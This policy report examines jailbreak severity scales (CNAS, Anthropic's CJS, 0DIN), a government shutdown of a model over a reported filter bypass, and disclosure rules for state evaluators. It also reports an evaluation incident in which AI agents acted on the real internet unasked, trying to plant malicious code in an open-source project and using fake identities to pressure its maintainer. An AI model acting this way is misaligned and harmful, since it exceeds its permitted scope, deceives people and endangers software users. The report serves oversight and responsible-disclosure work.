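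### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, under Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that were supposed to catch risky requests about hacking and pass them to Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model.

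According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. However, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reported in Fable 5's model card that AISI built a jailbreak. Within hours, AISI had a version that worked in single exchanges, and within days it had extended the jailbreak to longer agentic tasks. It is unclear how many kinds of request the jailbreak worked on.

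The American government reacted to a different finding. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the filters, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure recommends. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Fable's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

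According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

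The order therefore targeted a domestic developer's foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and citizens of allied countries. Axios notes that Anthropic already kept its most advanced models from foreign adversaries, so most of the people the order newly excluded lived in friendly or neutral countries. But an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had found a way to keep it running for Americans. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials thought, the earlier demand to withdraw the model was a better response to the danger than the order.

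Talks went on for more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

No published account describes CAISI taking part in the decision to issue the order, even though the centre belongs to the department that issued it. CAISI's head held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But it was Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI's researchers later tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought well of safeguards that the government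 had treated as a national security threat. Only Anthropic has reported this verdict, just as only OpenAI reported AISI's verdict on OpenAI's safeguards.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had the power to impose the controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. It also doubts that answering a prompt counts as exporting the model, since the user never receives its weights or code. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

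### What the two sides disagreed about

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said, as Fortune (2026) reported, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied in the same article that officials gave no details in their first call and that the company never refused to fix anything.

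The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Anthropic evidently did not take the models down within 90 minutes, and it told officials that the finding was minor. Officials who believed they had found a serious threat could have taken this as a refusal.

Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about what the jailbreak made possible. Officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed identified only a few minor, known flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

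Anthropic's later tests mostly support its position. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from its first statement. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, and it named eight of them, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat them without Amazon's report.

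One outsider, Katie Moussouris, did read that report, after Anthropic privately showed it to her. She runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and that the requests that worked were ordinary defensive ones. She added that turning the answers into scripts that test repairs took several manual steps. She concluded that this was the most valuable work AI can do for defenders, and not a bypass.

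Moussouris also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she had little obvious reason to embarrass the department. But Anthropic chose to show her the report, and she couldn't assess anything the other five companies had told the government. Anthropic believed officials had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies had found something worse, nobody has made it public.

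She was partly wrong to write that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, as she had predicted. She complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the safeguards now flag defensive work and send it to weaker models.

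The deeper disagreement was about what to measure. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the relevant danger is what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely, and any bypass is a sign that they might. Anthropic measured only what the bypass had obtained. It had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It argued that a jailbreak that got answers only to requests within that margin had not obtained anything that mattered.

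Testers could have checked which view fitted this case by varying the technique and seeing whether it ever produced help that weaker models couldn't give. No published account mentions anyone in government doing this before the letter went out.

### Two ways to measure severity

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It would judge each jailbreak on four axes:

- Universality: whether it works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one field such as hacking, or across several fields.
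- Depth: whether it works for one exchange, for a longer conversation, or for long tasks that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting help is, from things people can already get elsewhere to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from one expert team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

CNAS attaches no numbers to these ratings. It wants the government's response to grow with the risk, from having the developer patch the jailbreak, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. But it doesn't explain which combination of ratings would justify which response.

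Anthropic's scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, does use numbers. It is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) and runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes and adds the results:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
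- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total across the axes sets a minimum rating, which the scorer can raise but not lower. The scorer might raise it, for example, if a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, or if the weakness will take a long time to fix.

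*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A published prompt that switches off a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while one that produces an attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0. A third example is a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, the severe flaw in the logging program Log4j. It would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner can detect it.

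Comparing a jailbreak's help with what existing tools offer makes sense when a government is deciding whether to withdraw one model, since attackers who can get the same help elsewhere lose nothing from the withdrawal. This comparison works less well for judging a whole industry. If ten companies sell models that will all help with the same attack, each jailbreak scores zero because the other nine models offer the same help. Open-weight models also lower the scores permanently, because nobody can withdraw them.

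The same test makes some reports on foreign models less alarming. CAISI's 94% figure for DeepSeek under a common jailbreak suggests high scores for breadth and discoverability. But the jailbreak would still be rated CJS-0 if DeepSeek's answers gave attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provided.

### Scoring Fable 5 and GPT-5.5

AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, from April 2026, makes a useful comparison with Amazon's technique. The public facts about the two support roughly these ratings:

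| Axis | Amazon's technique on Fable 5 | AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS: universality | Low; one kind of task | Medium; every malicious cyber request tried, but only one field |
| CNAS: depth | Low to medium; people did several steps by hand | High; worked in long agentic tasks |
| CNAS: unlocks | Low on Anthropic's evidence, high on the officials' account | Probably high for April 2026 |
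| CNAS: diffusion | Low at first, higher once descriptions became public | Low; no sign that AISI published it |
| CJS: capability gain | 0 on Anthropic's evidence | Probably 3 or 4 out of 4 |
| CJS: breadth | Low | High |
| CJS: ease of weaponisation | Medium | Probably high |
| CJS: discoverability | Anything from 0 to the maximum | Close to 0 |
| CJS: overall | CJS-0 | Probably medium or high |

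The scorer's judgement matters most for Fable 5's capability gain score. On Anthropic's evidence, that score is zero, so the other three axes don't count. An official who thought the technique gave attackers even slightly more than they already had would score it 1 and then add the other three scores, so a one-point disagreement can change the total by much more than one point.

Discoverability poses a different problem, because the same technique can fit both ends of the scale. Anthropic gives the maximum score to a technique so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's technique seems to have been both easy to find and confidential. Its score also changed during the dispute, because people trying to show it was harmless described it in public.

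For GPT-5.5, the hardest question is how much ability the model kept after AISI jailbroke it. AISI's testers needed six hours, which keeps the discoverability score low, as does AISI's silence about the method. The six hours don't affect ease of weaponisation, because Anthropic scores that from the moment an attacker has the technique. The rating for capability gain also depends on the date. In April few people had access to anything as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but by June Anthropic was using it as an example of what everyone already had.

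The GPT-5.5 jailbreak was the more serious of the two on either scale, unless the officials were right about what Amazon's technique gave access to. Yet GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, and The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* notes that it faced no comparable restriction.

It would be a weak defence for officials to say that only Mythos-level models concerned them, because GPT-5.5 had matched an earlier version of Mythos in AISI's hacking tests, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored only modestly above its predecessor. Other things may have influenced the government more than severity did. The government had fought with Anthropic for months over military use of the company's models, and Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report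 that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

An older scale shows how much depends on the weights. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 with the formula

$$10 \times (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3S + 0.3D)$$

where *V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* the share of tested models, *S* the share of subjects it works on, and *D* a rating of the outputs. A jailbreak that worked on every vendor, model and subject would get 7 points even if *D* were zero. Under CJS, the same jailbreak would score zero if its outputs gave attackers nothing new. 0DIN's scale is useful for deciding how many developers to warn, but a government thinking of withdrawing a model would learn more from CJS.

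### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the design of its scale. On 12 June it argued that the jailbreak was minor because other models could do the same. Less than three weeks later it proposed a scale on which any jailbreak scores zero if that argument holds. The criterion is still reasonable. CNAS had proposed something similar four days earlier, though it treats existing availability as one of several considerations and doesn't let it settle the assessment alone.

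The rule against lowering a total doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a company that wants a low score can rate capability gain low from the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers already dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are and set their own timetables for improving safeguards, even though FAR.AI tests models for many of the leading companies.

These ratings could also determine which jailbreaks the government hears about. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks, so the company judges, at least initially, which ones qualify. Its public statements can be just as selective. Anthropic later reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means what it does on the CJS scale, that statement rules out only the top level, and there could have been several jailbreaks one level down.

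Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* proposes instead giving the scale to an established security organisation, preferably OWASP, which is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws. The article acknowledges that its author is a founding member of that project. Other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, so the move would reduce the developers' influence without removing it. Another possible template is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which grades attacks on eight open-weight systems using AI evaluators calibrated against human ratings and withholds details that would help attackers. But it tests only single exchanges, so it can't measure what CNAS calls depth.

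CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to do the scoring. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try it on other companies' models before rating it. For Fable 5, this would have addressed the main factual dispute, perhaps within days, without relying on Anthropic for the answer. CAISI has the skills for this, since it already runs the same tests on Chinese and American models.

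But neither agency is neutral. The NSA had reportedly argued for export controls before there was a jailbreak to score, and it may want some jailbreaks for its own use. CAISI answers to the commerce secretary, who signed the order. CAISI's scores would be more convincing if it published a rating and a reason for each axis, so that AISI or a university could challenge them without seeing the attack string. AISI could also score American models itself, but only if it can test them. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

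A government would be unwise to base its response to a jailbreak on a severity score alone. For years, American federal agencies set deadlines for fixing software flaws using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by score alone was no better than choosing at random, and reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since replaced those rules. The scores didn't account for whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or could reach it. Jailbreak scores similarly don't account for where a model is used, although the same jailbreak does far more damage in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

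## What do public reports do to relations between governments and access to models?

The Fable 5 order applied to allies as well as rivals. Britain, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model's safeguards before launch, spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In September, the White House also asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them.

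There is very little evidence that published reports on jailbreaks caused any recent dispute. China and the United States had many other disagreements, and the argument over British access was mainly about whose officials would see American models first. Evaluators might still worry that their own publications will cause disputes like these. A rival government could respond with damaging reports about the evaluator's domestic companies, and an ally could stop its developers from sharing models.

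### How China has responded

On 17 July 2026, the day CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2, President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo performance by one country. He also warned against stretching national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) interprets the warning as a dig at the United States.

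The shared date is probably a coincidence. Officials usually prepare a president's speech well in advance, and Xi had bigger American policies to complain about, including export controls and threats of sanctions against Chinese AI companies.

Xi also promised that China would work with countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chatham House says WAICO is meant to counterbalance American influence over global AI norms. China would have wanted such a body even if the Americans had not tested DeepSeek. Nothing in Chatham House's account suggests that WAICO will test models itself.

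The Chinese reactions that are easiest to document were not replies to CAISI. DeepSeek's statement to CERT/CC, which disputed whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, came six months before CAISI's first report. The journal 文化纵横 was criticising a think tank when it treated American security warnings as a pretext. We therefore lack evidence that CAISI's reports made relations with China worse. Beijing or the companies may still have objected privately or in statements that drew little attention abroad.

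It is also unclear whether Chinese state laboratories publish similar reports on American models. AsiaOne reported a Chinese safety group's results in October, but the group was criticising DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so its work isn't equivalent to CAISI's reports on foreign models.

A laboratory that wanted to copy CAISI could start by downloading an American open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, which requires no one's permission. Suppose it announced that gpt-oss had answered 90% of malicious requests and a Chinese chatbot only 10%. American officials would probably ask whether the laboratory had warned OpenAI, who had written the requests, and whether the Chinese chatbot had filters that the downloaded model lacked. Chinese readers can fairly ask the same questions about CAISI's reports.

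Only the American side is on record about the jailbreak reports, but the dispute over copying is much better documented. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation in September 2026. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July.

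Copying another company's model is also a separate issue from neglecting safeguards, since a company can train a copied model to refuse dangerous requests. But the same government makes both complaints about some of the same companies, within weeks of each other. An engineer at Moonshot could easily see a jailbreak report as part of a trade dispute, and might then be slower to act on it.

Test results could do more diplomatic damage if the United States used them to justify a ban on Chinese models. Chatham House noted in July that the administration was reportedly considering one, and urged Britain not to join because British start-ups need cheap open-weight models to compete. It cited an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It wanted Britain to rely instead on AISI's technical reputation and to judge models by what they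 do, regardless of who built them.

AISI had published its assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI the day before. Working with CAISI may have made AISI look less independent of Washington to people in Beijing. AISI could reduce that impression by naming American models and publishing equally detailed findings about them.

### Why Britain lost early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners in the US and abroad.

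British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American developers, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. At that point, Mythos 5.1 could reasonably be seen as an exception. Only days earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't have Mythos 5.1 either, but it was about to start testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

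By the end of the month, an exception looked less likely. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, takes the reported request to cover the models released that week.

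*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

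The security reason is plausible, because a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems, and officials would want time to fix those systems before more people used it. That would justify a short head start, but it is a weaker reason to keep AISI waiting until after a public release, when anyone with an account can use the model.

The official's claim about "every" new model is harder to accept. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and Ticong points out that AISI was also allowed to test Mythos 5, even though, after a US government review, only selected American organisations could otherwise use it. Perhaps American officials had finished with both models by the time AISI got them. The policy may have been looser in practice than the official described, or stricter from September.

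Official policy had preferred American testers since early June, shortly before the Fable 5 order. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that an executive order that month provided for the US government to preview certain powerful models before any other "trusted partner". The arrangement is nominally voluntary, and the threshold for including a model is classified. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, by July the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

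News outlets disagreed about how forceful the September request was. Most wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that it had "ordered" them. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, which had good reason to treat a request as an instruction because in June it had disagreed with officials about a jailbreak and lost the use of its two best models for more than two weeks.

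### Did AISI's testing incident play a part?

Just before the dispute, AISI had a serious accident while comparing two simulated networks on which AI agents practise hacking. It had run a challenge 122 times with seven models. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken actions on the real internet that nobody had asked for. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

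In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the person whose approval it needed. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

The institute accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters, and it had no system designed to monitor the tests in real time. It had also misconfigured some instructions, which made the task seem impossible by the intended route. AISI told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, before publishing its account in August, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind.

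The incident led Anthropic to pause some external cyber evaluations and tighten containment and monitoring, according to Ticong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cyber evaluations. It would have been understandable if Anthropic hesitated to send a stronger model to the same testers, who would again want its filters switched off.

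However, nobody involved has publicly given this as the reason. Anthropic didn't explain its decision, and the American official talked about securing US systems. The executive order also came almost two months before the incident. OpenAI's model had misbehaved in the same tests, yet OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later. The incident may have made Anthropic more willing to go along with the White House, but the American policy alone can explain the missing model.

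Jailbreak reports are an even less likely cause, because earlier ones did not stop companies from giving AISI new models. AISI announced its automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters in February, and both companies kept giving it new models afterward. OpenAI's system cards disclosed further British jailbreaks in April and July, and OpenAI still gave AISI new models after July.

The jailbreak finding that most clearly harmed an ally's access was reported privately. Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak to Anthropic and then to American officials, who issued the order that Britain failed to avoid. Keeping a finding private doesn't prevent a diplomatic dispute if one government learns of it first and responds by restricting everyone else's access.

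### Where access stands now

The White House reversed its request in October. The Telegraph first reported the change on 11 October, and *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that developers could again share models with Britain early without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher adds that the change covers Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

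Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the news the next day (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

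Permission to share models doesn't guarantee that a developer will share them. Neither of AISI's later publications shows that it received a model released after 12 October in time to test it before release. AISI published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, during the dispute, but it had received that model before the request became public. Its 23 October post about Mythos 5 examined the July incident.

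The two posts show that AISI was still willing to publish unflattering findings about American models while its access was in doubt and soon after that access returned. Outsiders can't see what it chose not to publish. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute already kept much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. Since September, its staff have had to consider how the White House, as well as the developer, might react to a report.

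An institute that doesn't test a model before release can still find flaws afterward, but Ticong notes that it can no longer influence the safeguards before launch. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI was unusually well placed to check this improvement because it had seen Mythos 5 misbehave on the real internet, but it didn't get the chance before the release.

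AISI could still have tested Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, by signing up as a customer. It would then have worked much as CAISI does with Chinese models, after release and without the developer's help. But CAISI can download most Chinese models and run them without filters, which AISI could not have done with Fable 5.1.

### What the dispute says about relying on goodwill

Commentators quoted by The Next Web disagreed about how much Britain had lost. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considered it a loss for safety in general because AISI has more overall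 capacity than CAISI.

The October reversal suggests that McBride was too pessimistic about the short term, because a month of lobbying changed the policy. But in the answer about permanence, Narayan accepts McBride's main premise that British access depends on decisions in Washington, which Britain can influence but not control.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could stop developers from quietly declining an invitation to be tested, but it would be less useful against a determined American government. If Britain required a test before release and the United States forbade it, a company would have to break one country's rules or keep its model out of Britain. If the company withheld a model as valuable as Mythos 5.1, Britain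 might lose more than the developer would.

Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access between governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. Britain has tried a version of this. In April 2024, the British and American institutes signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI. Later that year, they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. The agreement evidently didn't stop the White House from asking developers to keep models from Britain in 2026. A useful guarantee would have to bind the White House, but a future president could still withdraw from it.

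### What the International Network has agreed

Institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to share resources and evaluate models together, and Britain has led or co-led many of its activities, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are based, was not a founding member.

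In 2026 the members concentrated on how to test models. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced in April that the UK would publish best practice on evaluation at the institutes' next meeting, in July. The Network then met in Seoul to continue outlining international best practice. AISI's posts about the Network's work in February and July mention "open questions" in their titles, so the members hadn't settled everything.

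AISI's summaries of those posts don't mention any rule for publishing results about non-members' models. The institutes seem to decide for themselves. AISI and CAISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 in their own names, not the Network's, on 23 July, the same day AISI posted about the Seoul meeting. Japan's institute later published its results for GLM-5.3 separately, having scored the model differently from CAISI.

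Shared testing methods would remove that kind of mismatch, but an institute would still have to decide whether to warn Z.ai before publishing and which details to leave out. Members may find it harder to agree on those questions, because CAISI has orders to publish on Chinese models, while AISI depends on American companies for access and prefers not to name them when it compares safeguards.

The Network could itself cause friction between allies. According to The Next Web's account of McBride's argument, a British-led group of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. There is no evidence that this view influenced the White House's request in September.

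Public reports can also improve relations. Kendall told reporters that AISI's evaluation of an early version of Mythos, published in April, had made many other countries "extremely interested" in working with the institute. The evaluation described what an American model could do to poorly defended networks, which was useful to any government protecting its own. It named the model, which Anthropic had voluntarily let AISI access.

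## What rules should a state evaluator follow?

The institutes have begun to agree on how to test models, but none of them, including CAISI and AISI, seems to have published a policy on what to do after finding a safeguard failure. Staff therefore decide case by case, and outsiders can't tell whether they treat developers alike.

### What the institutes have put in writing

UK AISI evidently has a disclosure procedure, since it described its February 2026 announcement of its automated attack as part of "our responsible disclosure process". But none of the posts it had listed by 26 October is devoted to explaining that process. Outsiders can only infer it from that case, in which AISI gave six weeks' notice and withheld the attack strings and code.

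The closest thing to a policy is UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The institute said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with limits on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and it took no responsibility for developers' decisions to release a model. It listed safeguards among its tests, but didn't explain when it would tell a developer about a broken safeguard, how long it would then wait before publishing, or whether it would name the model. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published advice in September 2025, but only for developers who receive reports.

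CAISI has instructions instead of a policy. Khanna (2026), a letter to the commerce secretary from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes a key sentence of the AI Action Plan. It tells CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, "as appropriate", for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". That sentence concerns propaganda, so it gives CAISI no guidance on jailbreaks. (Khanna's complaint is that CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda too.)

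CAISI has renegotiated its agreements with American developers, which cover testing before and after release. Those agreements may contain promises about disclosure, but Khanna cites reports that CAISI removed documents about them from public view.

The executive order of June 2026 sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The NSA can therefore withhold some of the government's findings from developers. Later that month CNAS urged CAISI and the NSA to create a standing process for jailbreaks, including a step for authorising public disclosure, which suggests that they had no such process.

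German law comes closer to providing the missing rules. It normally requires the country's security agency to inform a manufacturer before warning the public, and to correct its own errors promptly. An evaluator's policy would need those two duties and about five more.

### Notify the developer first, wherever it is based

A developer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and it may also spot a mistake in the test. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Z.ai's engineers were the most likely to notice a wrong setting.

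Many American officials would object to telling a Chinese company anything. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector", which would mean that anything the institute tells Z.ai also reaches the Chinese government. China's two-day reporting rule makes this concern realistic, but mainly for jailbreaks that also work on American models and for attacks on agents that people outside China use. In those cases, the institute should warn the other developers first and give them time to respond. Notice to an American company may not stay private either. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the White House two days after the model's release.

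State evaluators should notify developers even when a jailbreak technique is already well known, because developers can miss public jailbreaks. DeepSeek may have missed the old one that still worked on V4 Pro. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notified none of the three companies because its techniques were already well known. That is understandable for a lone researcher, but a government institute has less excuse, because it can send a message with very little effort.

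The institute also has to decide what to send the developer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends telling developers the general cause of a failure but withholding the test prompts, because a developer that has the prompts can train its model to pass the test without making it any safer. However, Anthropic was able to restructure its filters because it had seen an actual jailbreak. An institute can mostly satisfy both concerns by sending the jailbreak with only some of the harmful requests it tested. If it used 30 requests, it could send five and keep the other 25 for checking the repair.

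### Set a deadline, and shorten it when abuse is under way

If there is no deadline, the developer decides when the public finds out. For closed models, 45 days is a reasonable limit. CERT/CC uses it for software, and it is close to the six weeks that AISI allowed in February. When the deadline passes, the institute should announce that the jailbreak exists and say whether anyone has verified a fix, but keep the attack string private.

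A seven-day embargo is enough if attackers are already using the jailbreak, because the embargo then mainly keeps it secret from their victims. There must be evidence that they are using that particular jailbreak or a close variant. If evidence of abuse in general were enough, every deadline would be seven days, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave already cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The best evidence is usually in the developer's logs, so the access agreement should require the developer to search them and report what it finds. There may be no logs to search for a model that people run on their own machines.

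Deadlines do little to get released weights repaired, but they still help the companies that host the model, which can use a week's warning to add filters. If the weights haven't been released yet, the release date is the deadline that matters.

Developers may also refuse to invite an institute that publishes on a fixed date. Anthropic and OpenAI kept giving AISI models after it announced that it had beaten their filters, which is somewhat reassuring. But they had agreed to work with AISI on that attack, and a company might react differently to a deadline it dislikes. If the institute states the deadline before testing starts and gives every developer the same one, at least no company would feel singled out.

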